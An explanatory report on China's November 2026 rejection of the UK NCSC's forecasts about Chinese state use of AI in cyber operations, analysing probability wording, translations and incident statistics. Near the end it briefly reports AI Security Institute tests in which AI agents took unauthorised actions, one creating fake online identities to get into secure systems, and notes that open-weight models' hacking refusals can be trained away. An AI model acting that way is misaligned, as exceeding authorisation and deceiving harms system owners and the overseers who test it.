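# China's rejection of UK claims about a Chinese AI cyber threat, November 2026

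## What happened on 3 and 4 November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that leads Britain's defence against hacking, published its *Annual Review 2026*. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that China intends to use artificial intelligence (AI) against British infrastructure, and judged China the state best placed to do so. On 4 November a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about the review at a ministry press briefing. Mao expressed "serious concern", said the British were speculating without evidence, and accused them of reviving hacking allegations to hold back Chinese AI.

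The first reports of the review appeared just after midnight in London. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, quoted advance extracts from a speech that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, would give later that day. Chinese state media reacted before the Chinese government did. Late that evening in Beijing, the state-run Global Times published Guo and Li's *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (2026), in which Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy, dismissed the claims as grandstanding.

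Mao answered the next day. Jiemian's *英政府报告称2028年中国“极有可能”频繁利用AI搞黑客活动，外交部回应* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the exchange, was online by 15:33 Beijing time, about 31 hours after the Reuters story. The phrase 严重关切 in the Chinese text became "serious concern" in Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) and "grave concern" in Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). The reporter had asked only about China, whereas the NCSC had written of "China, Russia, and other nation states", in a sentence that Constantin quoted in *NCSC annual review* (2026), an article for the technology site The Next Web.

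### The NCSC and its annual review

The NCSC is part of GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), Britain's signals intelligence agency, which gathers intelligence from communications and electronic systems. Unlike most of GCHQ, the NCSC works largely in public. Parliament's research office, POST, lists the attackers the NCSC deals with as foreign states, criminals after money, politically motivated "hacktivists" and insiders.

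The NCSC's tie to GCHQ affects what evidence it can publish. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an NCSC study of threats up to 2028, describes how the centre's assessment team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. The team can therefore publish a conclusion while withholding some of the reasons for it. Mao's objection that there is no evidence may be true of what the British have published, but outsiders cannot check whether they hold evidence they have not released.

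*The State of the Cyber Nation*, the NCSC's 2026 annual review, covers the agency's tenth year, from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026, and warns British organisations about the threats they face. Constantin reported that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 incidents "nationally significant", which covers the top three grades of its severity scale. In the previous review, 204 of 429 incidents had that rating. Most of the successful attacks in the latest year relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and known software flaws.

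Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, called the 2025 edition of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) annual review a snapshot of the country's security. He wrote that an annual review is "not a vehicle for announcing government policy" (*Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, 2025). The 2026 edition fits that description. In its press release, *Cyber chief*, the NCSC called on British boardrooms to invest urgently in resilience and blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

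### The standing of a briefing answer

China expresses public diplomatic displeasure at several levels, and Mao's answer was at a low one. The highest level is a statement in the name of the Chinese government, followed by a statement in the name of the Foreign Ministry. Both are rare. In a 2020 paper for the research service of the US Congress, *China's Foreign Ministry Statements Signal Heightened Concern About U.S. Actions*, Lawrence counted seven government statements and 27 Foreign Ministry statements since 1995. Mao was replying to a reporter, which ministry spokespeople do at every regular briefing, on whatever reporters ask.

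A formal protest goes directly to the other government. In April 2025, for instance, a senior Chinese official summoned the Philippine ambassador in Beijing and "lodged serious representations" over Taiwan and security matters, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Asian Affairs of the Foreign Ministry* (2025).

China had made a similar protest to Britain eleven months before Mao spoke. On 9 December 2025 the UK government announced sanctions on two companies based in China, i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group, for cyber attacks on Britain and its allies. Within two days another Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China had "lodged serious protests" in both Beijing and London (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the UK’s Sanctions on Two China-based Companies*, 2025). The news agency AFP translated this as "stern representations"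 (*Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms*, Arab News).

In November 2026 Xinhua, Global Times and Jiemian all reported Mao's words, but none reported a protest. China may also have complained privately, but it did not publicise any complaint. Its milder response fits the milder provocation, since the November review punished nobody, whereas the December measures punished two companies.

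The phrase "serious concern" is a poor guide to a statement's rank, which depends on who issues it and how. Lawrence's list includes a March 2003 Foreign Ministry statement about the American invasion of Iraq that has the same phrase in English.

### Cyber operations, infrastructure and attribution

A cyber operation is unauthorised entry into computer systems, or disruption of them, in order to spy, steal, sabotage or extort. Intruders who spy usually hope that nobody notices. Disruption is meant to stop something from working, as in the attempted attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. Had it succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost electricity in winter, according to the AP report *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (ABC News, 2026).

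Horne uses the term "prepositioning" for something between espionage and disruption, in which an intruder gains a foothold in a system and keeps it for possible later use. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reports Horne's warning that adversaries are doing this now. A foothold in a power company's network could be used for spying or sabotage, so finding one does not establish what the intruder intended.

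Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. The attackers are mostly criminals, and the damage can spread well beyond the organisation they target, for example to patients when a hospital loses its computers or to shoppers when a food distributor does.

Critical national infrastructure means the services a country cannot do without. The British definition includes energy, transport, defence, food, health and finance. Much of this infrastructure depends on computers that control physical equipment. Horne's examples included electricity switching, sluice gates, dams and refrigeration. Attackers had hit the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets weeks before the review came out.

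Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an operation. A government may keep it secret or make it public, as Britain did with i-Soon and as Britain and the EU did when they blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service for the attack in Poland. An attribution can also cover many incidents together. In a lecture at RUSI in June 2026, Horne said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May, and that it believed about 75% had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This total gives a sense of scale but does not identify a particular case to which an accused government could respond. "State-linked" is also a broad term that covers government units, and companies or groups that work for a government or operate with its tolerance.

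An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can run it or alter it, including by training away its refusals to help with hacking. The developer can't watch for abuse of these copies or close users' accounts, as it could if it offered the model only through its own website.

### What "highly likely by 2028" means

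"Highly likely" is a technical term in British intelligence work. Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, developed a common scale of probability words in the early 2000s, and analysts across the British intelligence community now use an updated form, according to a UK government news story. The current version, in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), has seven steps:

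| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts prefer words to figures because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. There are gaps between the ranges, so an analyst who puts a chance at 77% has to choose the range above or the one below. The NCSC used the same scale in its January 2024 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, which tied its terms to set ranges of likelihood.

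As well as rating probability, analysts can rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complex or changeable the subject is. An analyst might think an event highly likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it relies on thin reporting that next month's reporting could overturn.

Journalists did not keep to the scale when they reported on the review. The NCSC judged an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 "highly likely". AP wrote that Britain "will likely face" AI attacks, and Guo and Li wrote that AI "will probably" enable such an attack. Read as terms on the scale, "likely" and "probably" would mean a chance of 55 to 75%, which is lower than the NCSC's forecast.

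The question to Mao was based on an NCSC forecast that China, Russia and other states are "highly likely" to "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028 to pursue their geopolitical goals. The NCSC uses "highly likely" to mean a chance of 80 to 90%, which leaves a 10 to 20% chance that this will not happen.

A single miss would therefore not prove the NCSC wrong, although it would be some evidence against it. Suppose the NCSC gives its forecast an 85% chance of coming true and a sceptic gives it 50%. A miss then has a probability of 15% on the NCSC's view and 50% on the sceptic's, so a neutral observer who sees one should multiply the odds in the sceptic's favour by more than three. A run of forecasts would be a much better test. If the NCSC made ten independent forecasts, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that five or fewer came true would be only about 3%. A record that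 bad would be good evidence that the agency uses "highly likely" too freely.

It is harder to say what would show that the forecast was wrong. In January 2024 the NCSC already held that attackers of every type, including states, were using AI to some degree. The new forecast is that state hackers will use it "routinely", so a few more examples would not fulfil it. The forecast would look wrong if, at the end of 2028, investigators were still finding AI in only an occasional state operation, or only in minor tasks such as translating emails, though the NCSC could reply that the best operations go undetected.

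The date is also imprecise, since "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year, and the NCSC's own headline uses "within two years". If Russia used AI routinely and China did not, the forecast would be half right, but wrong about China, which is the part Beijing disputes. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* address some of these problems by telling analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would alter their uncertainty about a judgement.

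The ransomware forecast is easier to check, because one well-documented attack on critical infrastructure with AI-powered malware would fulfil it. It names no attacker, so an attack by a criminal gang would prove the NCSC right without providing any evidence about China. Horne's statement about Chinese intent is harder to check than either forecast, because "highly likely has the intent" describes a government's present state of mind and predicts no event that could later be confirmed or ruled out.

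### Two meanings of "Chinese AI cyber threat"

The phrase "Chinese AI cyber threat" can refer to the Chinese state and hackers linked to it using any country's AI to break into systems, or to AI models made in China, whoever uses them. Only the first meaning covers a Chinese intelligence unit that writes malware with an American model, and only the second covers a criminal gang in Europe that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. Better defences and sanctions on hackers address the conduct of a state, while a ban on certain models addresses a product.

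The NCSC's quoted words concern the Chinese state. The forecast for 2028 is about what "nation states" will do, and Horne's sentence is about intent, which a government can have but software does not. Neither mentions where the AI comes from. Global Times obscured the distinction between the Chinese state and Chinese-made AI when it reported Mao's answer. Its headline referred to British claims "regarding Chinese AI", and its opening sentence to a threat "posed by China's artificial intelligence".

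That wording makes Mao's accusation sound more natural than the British text does, because a warning about Chinese-made models would be a warning against buying or using them. Horne's claim that China is the state "best positioned" to use AI against British infrastructure does also relate to Chinese industry, since a strong domestic AI industry is presumably part of what puts China in that position. The reporter who questioned Mao also called China a major AI power. An official in Beijing could hear Horne's claim as a complaint about the industry, even though he was talking about what the Chinese state might do with AI.

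## What the UK's cyber agency said about China and AI

According to the NCSC, China already has the most capable hackers Britain faces and is better placed than other hostile states to use AI for hacking. AI lets capable hackers work faster and against more targets at once, and Britain has many old, poorly protected systems for them to search. If China's government wants access to British infrastructure, it has every reason to use AI to get it. Organisations can take years to replace old equipment, so a warning must come well before the attacks to be useful.

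The argument depends on a claim about what the Chinese government wants, which is the part outsiders are least able to check. It does not require AI to produce a new kind of attack, or proof that China has already used AI against Britain.

### The four claims

The NCSC and Horne made four claims relevant to China. The table splits the claim about intent and position into two rows because Horne gave a probability for only one part.

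| Claim | Who it concerns | When | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most sophisticated and sustained cyber activity against the UK | China | Now | None |
| Intent to use AI against critical infrastructure | China | Now | Highly likely |
| Best position to use AI against critical infrastructure | China | Now | None |
| Routine use of AI in cyber operations | China, Russia and other states | By 2028 | Highly likely |
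| A ransomware attack on critical infrastructure involving AI-powered malware | No named attacker | By 2028 | Highly likely |

The phrase "most sophisticated and sustained" ranks China by skill and persistence, not by damage or risk-taking, and the ranking does not depend on whether Chinese hackers use AI. *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC called Russia the most audacious cyber threat and cited Iran-linked groups as an example of indiscriminate disruption. In April 2026, at the annual CYBERUK conference in Glasgow, Horne had already described an "eye-watering level of sophistication" in China's military and intelligence agencies and called China "a peer competitor in cyberspace", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

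The claim about intent is the most serious of the four. In the advance text that The Straits Times carried, Horne said "we know" that China "highly likely has the intent" to turn AI on infrastructure and "other strategic targets", and called it the state "best positioned" to do so. It is odd to say "we know" before "highly likely", which leaves room for doubt. Horne also spoke of "operations", which can mean spying or prepositioning as well as sabotage, so he did not say that China intends to cause blackouts. "Best positioned" presumably meant best among hostile states, since he was not comparing China with Britain's allies.

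The forecast of routine use is a much weaker accusation. It covers several governments, and AI is a general-purpose tool that most large organisations are adopting. An intelligence service that used AI every day to sort stolen documents would arguably fulfil the forecast. Someone could accept the forecast and still doubt that China intends to use AI against British power stations.

The NCSC did not link its ransomware forecast to China or any other actor, and a criminal gang is a more likely attacker than a Chinese intelligence unit. The forecast is still relevant to the dispute because several news reports mentioned it alongside China.

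### How the claims ran together

British officials were the first to combine some of these claims. Horne put China's intent, its position and the sophistication of its current activity into a single sentence. The headline of the NCSC press release describes Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", without mentioning ransomware or giving a probability.

Reporters compressed the claims further. The Reuters story in The Straits Times opened with the forecast of an AI-powered attack on infrastructure and added that China was "likely the best equipped to conduct such operations". Horne had stated China's ability flatly and used a probability word for its intent, but the story applied "likely" to its ability. In Global Times, Guo and Li joined the ransomware forecast to the words "with 'China best placed to launch AI-powered cyberattacks on Britain'".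 Readers would reasonably conclude from that sentence that the NCSC expected a Chinese ransomware attack.

The question to Mao Ning similarly altered what the NCSC had said. The fullest version is in Chinese, in a report by 孙 and 马 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：对英方使用推测性语言抹黑中国表示严重关切*. The reporter told Mao that the NCSC had described China as a major power in AI technology. The reporter added that by 2028 China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking, and that it was the "most complex and most sustained" cyber threat facing Britain. This version leaves out Russia and the other states, merges a forecast for 2028 with a judgement about the present, and uses "threat" (威胁) where the NCSC wrote "challenge".

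Xinhua's English report departed further from the NCSC's statement by merging two claims. In its version, China will routinely use AI for hacking by 2028, "which represents" the most sophisticated and sustained challenge to Britain. The NCSC used that description for Chinese hackers' existing activity, with or without AI. Global Times stayed closer to the original by joining the claims with "and".

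None of the three versions of the question mentions infrastructure or intent, so Mao was not asked about Horne's most serious claim. The charge that Britain was using "speculative language" fits a forecast about 2028 well, but fits the ranking of China's present activity less well, because the ranking is a judgement about things the NCSC believes have already happened, and evidence could in principle settle it.

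### How the NCSC thinks AI changes the threat

The review's chapter on AI, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), opens with the judgement that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. Constantin reported that the NCSC also called it "almost certain", the highest level on the British probability scale, that AI would act as a "force multiplier".

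The gains come at several stages of an attack. *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (The IT Nerd, 2026), a summary of the chapter, lists reconnaissance, social engineering, vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Reconnaissance means finding out what systems a target runs and who works there. Social engineering means tricking people into giving access, for instance with a convincing email. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software, and exploit development means writing code that uses the flaw to get in. People already do all of this by hand, and their time limits how many targets they can attack.

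The NCSC warned that AI could let attackers exploit software flaws more often before customers have installed the fix. When a company learns of a flaw in its product, it writes a correction, called a patch, which each customer then has to install. Large organisations often take weeks to do this because they have to test the patch first and may need to shut equipment down. An attacker who can find the flaw and write an exploit within that time can break into systems that are still unpatched.

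Horne told his audience there was "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He blamed old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale, and said he did not expect new forms of attack. The NCSC likewise judged that AI is more likely to extend existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026), a report by the Associated Press (AP).

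British officials have not been entirely consistent on this last point. At CYBERUK in April, Security Minister Dan Jarvis said that Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. He said experts and automated tools had missed some of them for more than two decades, according to The Record. The week before the review came out, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI in a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. Flaws like these had been in the code for years, but nobody could have "tolerated" them, because nobody knew about them. Horne's account fits neglected systems better than well-run ones, which AI also puts at some risk.

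### "Tech on the cheap"

Horne addressed most of his launch speech to British managers. *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026) begins with a woman running for a tube train, whose life takes one of two courses depending on whether she gets through the doors. In his view, British organisations must choose between paying for security now and explaining later why they did not.

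He complained that too many organisations and supply chains had for decades got away with "doing tech on the cheap". They kept equipment after its maker had stopped supporting it, or connected it to the internet without proper protection. This was often a reasonable risk, since an attacker with limited time was unlikely to get round to an obscure refrigeration controller or a small water company. AI lets attackers search for weaknesses quickly, so obscurity protects organisations less than it used to, and a flaw that was harmless for ten years can become dangerous even if the system hasn't changed.

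Horne's main example was the October 2026 attack on French supermarkets, in which hackers raised the temperature in refrigeration units and thawed food. The equipment was old, no longer received updates, and was connected directly to the internet with default passwords. Fridges elsewhere in Europe, including in Britain, had the same weakness, and Horne told AP that NCSC staff worked "through the night" to contact their owners. The case shows that badly maintained equipment is easy to break into, but it is not evidence about AI. Horne said it was not an AI attack, and he did not connect it to China.

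The NCSC asked organisations to take mostly familiar precautions, such as keeping devices up to date, limiting administrator access, and backing up important files and data. An administrator account can change almost anything on a system, so an intruder who steals one can do far more harm than with an ordinary login. Backups let a ransomware victim restore its data without paying. In April, Jarvis had announced the government's £90 million for cyber defence and a Cyber Resilience Pledge, under which large organisations would promise to treat security as a matter for the board.

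The NCSC's figures on how attackers get in support this emphasis on basics. Among large organisations, Constantin reported, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways:

- exploiting an application that faces the public internet
- phishing, meaning deceptive messages
- misuse of valid accounts
- exploiting services that let staff connect from elsewhere

Good maintenance and careful control of accounts would block many of these attacks, whoever the attacker was. These measures would not be enough to stop a patient intelligence service, which can look for another way in when the easy one is blocked, but they would make its work slower and more expensive.

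### The incident counts

The NCSC publishes yearly totals of the attacks it hears about and deals with. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the totals for the year to August 2025 and one figure for the year before.

| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

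Reports rose by 6% in the latest year, while incidents needing support fell by 21% and nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. Nationally significant incidents made up almost half of supported incidents in 2025 and less than a quarter in 2026. The most serious attacks on Britain appear to have become much rarer in the same year that the NCSC's warnings became more urgent.

It is unclear whether Britain had fewer serious incidents or the NCSC changed how it counts them. Insurance Times reported that in 2025 the term meant an incident with a serious impact on a large organisation or on government, or one that poses a considerable risk to central government or essential services. That is compatible with the 2026 description, which covers the top three grades of the severity scale. Any change may have been in how staff grade individual cases.

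Horne's statements suggest that something did change. In October 2025 he said that the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, which matches 204 in a year. In April 2026 he said that the rate had held roughly steady, according to The Record. At that rate, the NCSC would have handled about 120 incidents in the first 30 weeks of the review year, up to the start of April, well above the final total of 80 for all 52 weeks. The two figures can't both be right if they count the same thing over the same period. Perhaps Horne was using a looser count in April, or the NCSC later downgraded some cases.

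Horne also told CYBERUK in April that most of the nationally significant incidents his teams were handling now came "directly or indirectly" from states. If he meant a group of incidents that ran at four a week, his statement doesn't show that states were behind most of the 80 in the November review. "Indirectly" is also vague, and might include attacks by criminals whom a government merely tolerates.

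Horne said in his June lecture at RUSI that about 75% of more than 200 infrastructure incidents had links to states, which works out at 150 or more. This is a different measure from the count of nationally significant incidents because it covers incidents at infrastructure operators and suppliers, regardless of severity. Most of them presumably fell below the top three grades, since there were more than twice as many as the 80 in the review.

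Sources also disagree about the period the 200 incidents cover. RUSI, which hosted the lecture, gave it as the year to May 2026, whereas Computer Weekly (2026) gave it as January to May. RUSI's version is more plausible, because 200 infrastructure incidents in five months would be 40 a month, and the NCSC supported only about 28 incidents of every kind a month over the review year.

Horne's figures support his argument that governments are behind much of the serious hacking of Britain, but neither figure separates China from Russia, Iran or any other state. They are consistent with China accounting for most of the state-linked incidents or for a small minority of them.

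### Crime and the state threat

On the day the previous annual review came out, a RUSI commentator said in *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025) that the attacks the British public had noticed most that year were on businesses. The commentator called the state threat "ever present", especially in espionage, but said the most disruptive attacks had hit the retailers M&S and Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The commentator was sure that the Russian state had not directed these attacks, and concluded that cybercrime was having a bigger impact on Britain than China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

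The NCSC's own review contains good evidence for this view. Constantin reported that Jaguar Land Rover put the direct costs of the attack on the company at about £196 million, and that the NCSC named the attack as one reason the British economy grew by only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. At CYBERUK, Jarvis compared the damage to hundreds of masked criminals smashing up dealerships and driving away the cars. The review also cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, though this total does not separate criminal activity from state activity.

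Part of the NCSC's answer is that the balance between state and criminal attacks has shifted. According to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*, the 2025 review had linked a substantial share of incidents to "advanced persistent threat" actors, a category that included both state hackers and highly capable criminal groups. Six months later Horne said that states were behind most of the nationally significant cases. His claim is compatible with the RUSI commentator's because Horne was counting incidents and the commentator was comparing damage, and one criminal attack on a carmaker can cost more than a hundred thefts of government email.

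The other part of the answer is damage that has not happened yet. Unlike criminals, who have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom, spies try to stay hidden. An intruder who breaks into an electricity network to prepare for a later attack does no visible damage until that attack. If the NCSC is right that hostile states are doing this, the losses of 2025 are a poor guide to what those states could do in a crisis. The weakness of this argument is that the public has seen those losses but has to take the hidden threat largely on the government's word.

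The NCSC's most specific forecast about infrastructure is about ransomware. The measures it recommends would help against both criminal gangs and governments, so in practice it does not have to choose between the two.

### What the NCSC published about China and what it kept back

The NCSC was much more specific about Russia than about China. Its case study of the attack on Poland's energy grid gave a target, a date and a culprit, the FSB's Centre 16. The Reuters and AP reports of the review both gave prominence to the claims about China, but they mention no Chinese operation, victim or date, and they include the NCSC's conclusions about China without the reasoning behind them.

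Some of that reasoning may rest on classified intelligence, and how much of it the NCSC could publish differs from claim to claim. Skilled and persistent hackers leave evidence, such as malware, stolen accounts and victims who can describe what happened. A government can release much of this with little harm to its sources, and Britain has made specific accusations against Chinese companies elsewhere, for example with the sanctions of December 2025. China's position in AI is largely public because its companies publish models and research. The NCSC could therefore publish at least some evidence for both claims, though the review seems to have offered little.

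The best evidence of China's intent would be an intercepted order or a well-placed informant, and revealing either would let China close off the source. The NCSC may have such evidence, or it may have inferred the intent from Chinese hackers' past targets and from how useful AI is to anyone in their position. That inference would be reasonable, and the NCSC could publish it without exposing a source, but it would be a weaker basis for the words "we know". Horne did not say in the passage on China which of these he was relying on, and he gave no level of confidence to go with "highly likely".

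## What China said in reply

Mao Ning's answer was about 130 words long in English. Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong-based broadcaster close to the Chinese government, asked the question. Mao took it last, after questions on a climate summit, the American midterm elections and a possible meeting of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents. The official English text is in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 4, 2026* (2026).

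### The answer, claim by claim

Mao first objected to a "speculative accusation" made "despite the absence of evidence". Any forecast about 2028 is speculative, and the NCSC acknowledged this by giving its forecast a probability. The complaint about evidence is more serious, but Mao did not say whether she meant that no evidence exists or only that Britain had shown none.

Mao then called the cyber security risks arising from AI a challenge for all countries and said they required new rules made at the United Nations. She and the NCSC both think AI is making cyber security worse, but they disagree about who is responsible. The NCSC attributed the risk partly to the Chinese government, while Mao described it as a product of the technology that affects everyone, including China.

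Mao then said that Britain had "long politicized" cyber security, by which Chinese officials mean that it makes hacking accusations for political advantage. She gave no example. Her colleague Guo Jiakun had made a similar complaint when he accused Britain of "political manipulation" over the sanctions of December 2025.

Mao's most serious charge was that Britain was now using old hacking allegations as a pretext to curb China's AI development. She named no British ban, export control or other measure that would have this effect, so she did not say how Britain was acting on that motive. Even if she was right about the motive, the hacking allegations could still be true, and proving them would not rule out the motive she alleged.

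Mao said this conduct would not help mutual trust and would hurt Britain's credibility in international cooperation on AI. Britain has some reputation in this area because it hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where China signed the joint declaration. Mao did not say that China would withdraw from any talks or stop working with British officials.

She closed by saying that AI development should be open, serve everyone and be "safe, reliable and controllable". This is China's standard position on AI and does not address the NCSC's claims.

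### The Chinese and English versions

Different outlets carried noticeably different versions of the reply. *英方称中国未来“极有可能”利用AI开展黑客行动，外交部驳斥* (Zhou, 2026) gives a Chinese text. Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, published it at 15:44 Beijing time. The table compares it with two English versions.

| Chinese text in Zhou, translated literally | Chinese Foreign Ministry | Global Times |
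|---|---|---|
| Serious concern (严重关切) | "grave concern" | "serious concern" |
| Using speculative language to smear (抹黑) China | "wanton speculative accusation" | "speculative language to smear China" |
| Using the "old bottle" of hacking to hold the "new wine" of suppressing China's AI development | "rehashing hacking allegations as a pretext to curb China's AI development" | "new wine" of suppressing China's AI development, in the "old bottle" of "cyberattacks" |
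| This wrong practice (错误做法) | "This type of action" | "Such erroneous practice" |
| Governance of AI safety or security (安全) | "AI security governance" | "AI safety governance" |

The order of publication probably explains most of the differences. Global Times published its English report at 16:28, about an hour before the time shown on the ministry's English transcript, so its staff presumably made their own translation. Xinhua published in English at 20:35 and followed the ministry's wording almost exactly, but dropped "wanton".

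The ministry's translators made the answer milder in some places and harsher in others. They left out "smear" and "wrong", and translated 打压 as "curb", though it is closer to "suppress". They also added "wanton", which has no direct counterpart in the Chinese. They replaced the image of the bottle and the wine with the plainer "pretext". In Chinese, that image commonly describes new content in an old form. Here the old form is the accusation of hacking and the new content is the supposed campaign against Chinese AI.

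The reports also punctuated Mao's words differently. In Xinhua's Chinese report, Sun and Ma put quotation marks around the bottle, the wine and "hacking attacks" (黑客攻击). The marks around "hacking attacks" cast doubt on whether the attacks happened. Zhou used no such marks. Mao was speaking aloud, so the journalists and their editors chose the punctuation.

The ministry's English transcript changes the question more than the answer. Where the Chinese versions of the question say "major power in AI technology", the English says "a leading developer of AI-cyber capability". The first phrase describes an industry and could almost be a compliment, while the second is about hacking. Mao's complaint that Britain wants to hold back Chinese AI follows more naturally from the first. The English transcript also dates the review to 3 October, but the Chinese versions give only "the 3rd", so a translator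 probably added the wrong month.

All these outlets are official or close to it, so they are good sources for what the Chinese government wants people to hear. Global Times, for instance, is a combative tabloid that belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Neither Xinhua nor Global Times included a British response in its English report of Mao's answer. Mao speaks with authority about her government's position, but as a Foreign Ministry spokesperson she may know little about what Chinese military or intelligence hackers do.

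### What Mao left out

Mao did not deny any particular Chinese hacking operation, and the reporter had not named one. Mao also left out the general denial that Chinese officials often give, such as Guo's statement in December 2025 that China "stands against hacking" and fights it under the law. A promise not to use AI in cyber operations would have been the most direct reply to the forecast, but she did not make one.

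She announced no countermeasures or formal protest and did not demand that the NCSC withdraw its review. The language was also milder than it had been over the sanctions, when Xinhua's *China opposes UK's practice of political manipulation under guise of cybersecurity* (2025) reported that China was "strongly dissatisfied". The only consequences she mentioned were damage to trust and to Britain's credibility.

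The Chinese embassy in London often answers British accusations itself, but it does not seem to have issued a widely reported statement on the review. Three weeks earlier, it had responded to a spying accusation by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. An embassy spokesperson called the claims "completely fabricated and malicious slander" and urged British intelligence agencies to stop spreading false information, according to Global Times' *Chinese embassy rejects MI5 head‘s claims* (2026). The embassy had also replied to the NCSC's annual review in 2021, when its spokesperson said the accusations had "no factual basis", according to China Daily's *Embassy spokesperson's comment on the remarks by the UK side* (2021).

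Mao's "speculative" is weaker than the embassy's "fabricated", probably because she was answering a prediction, which it makes little sense to call fabricated. The embassy was responding to claims about things China had allegedly done. But the question to Mao also included the NCSC's judgement that China is the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge Britain faces now, and she did not address that separately.

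Because Mao did not address this, her answer gives outsiders no facts to compare with the NCSC's account. Her silence is not an admission. She gave a short answer at a briefing on many subjects, and governments rarely discuss their own intelligence operations in public. British ministers, for example, usually refuse to confirm or deny theirs.

### Xiao Xinguang's argument

Xiao Xinguang of Antiy had made a fuller argument the evening before, in Guo and Li's article for Global Times. Xiao is a software architect and knows the technical subject, but he is not independent, because a Chinese security company needs its government's goodwill and would risk it by publicly agreeing with the British.

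Xiao said that Western countries had "spared no effort" to turn highly capable AI into a weapon, and that China had not done so. He said it was incoherent for Western institutions to accuse China and others, because those institutions were the first to identify what these systems could do. He thought the real aim was to keep the West's ability to launch AI attacks "at any time" while denying the countries it threatens the right to build a deterrent. He also accused some British politicians and agencies of supporting an American push to let private companies carry out cyber strikes for the state.

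Guo and Li added two examples. One was a June 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency deploy its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, and had placed engineers inside the agency. The newspaper could not establish whether those engineers were helping with live operations. One person close to the matter said Mythos would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran.

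The other example came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In August, Reuters reported that the institute had found AI agents taking unauthorised actions during its tests, including one that created fake online identities to get into secure systems. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

The Financial Times report supports Xiao's claim about the West much better than the institute's tests do. If the report is right, an American intelligence agency is preparing to use AI for the kind of activity that the NCSC expects from China. The tests are evidence that Western models can behave dangerously, but they are hard to describe as turning AI into a weapon, because the agents were exceeding what their testers had authorised and a British government body chose to publish the results.

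Xiao's charge of incoherence is also weak, because someone who discovers that a tool is dangerous has good reason to warn that a rival may use it. Hypocrisy would be a better charge, since Western governments may themselves be doing what they condemn in advance. That would damage their moral standing but would not make the forecast about China less likely to come true.

Xiao's point about deterrence is hard to reconcile with Mao's complaint about speculation. A country needs offensive tools to deter an attack by threatening to hit back. If countries that feel threatened by Western AI have a right to such tools, China has a motive to build them, and an outsider should expect Chinese hackers to be using AI by 2028. Xiao did not say that China was building a deterrent, and the "countermeasures" he also mentioned could be purely defensive. But a Chinese force ready to retaliate against British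 power stations would look much like the threat Horne described, even if Beijing considered it defensive.

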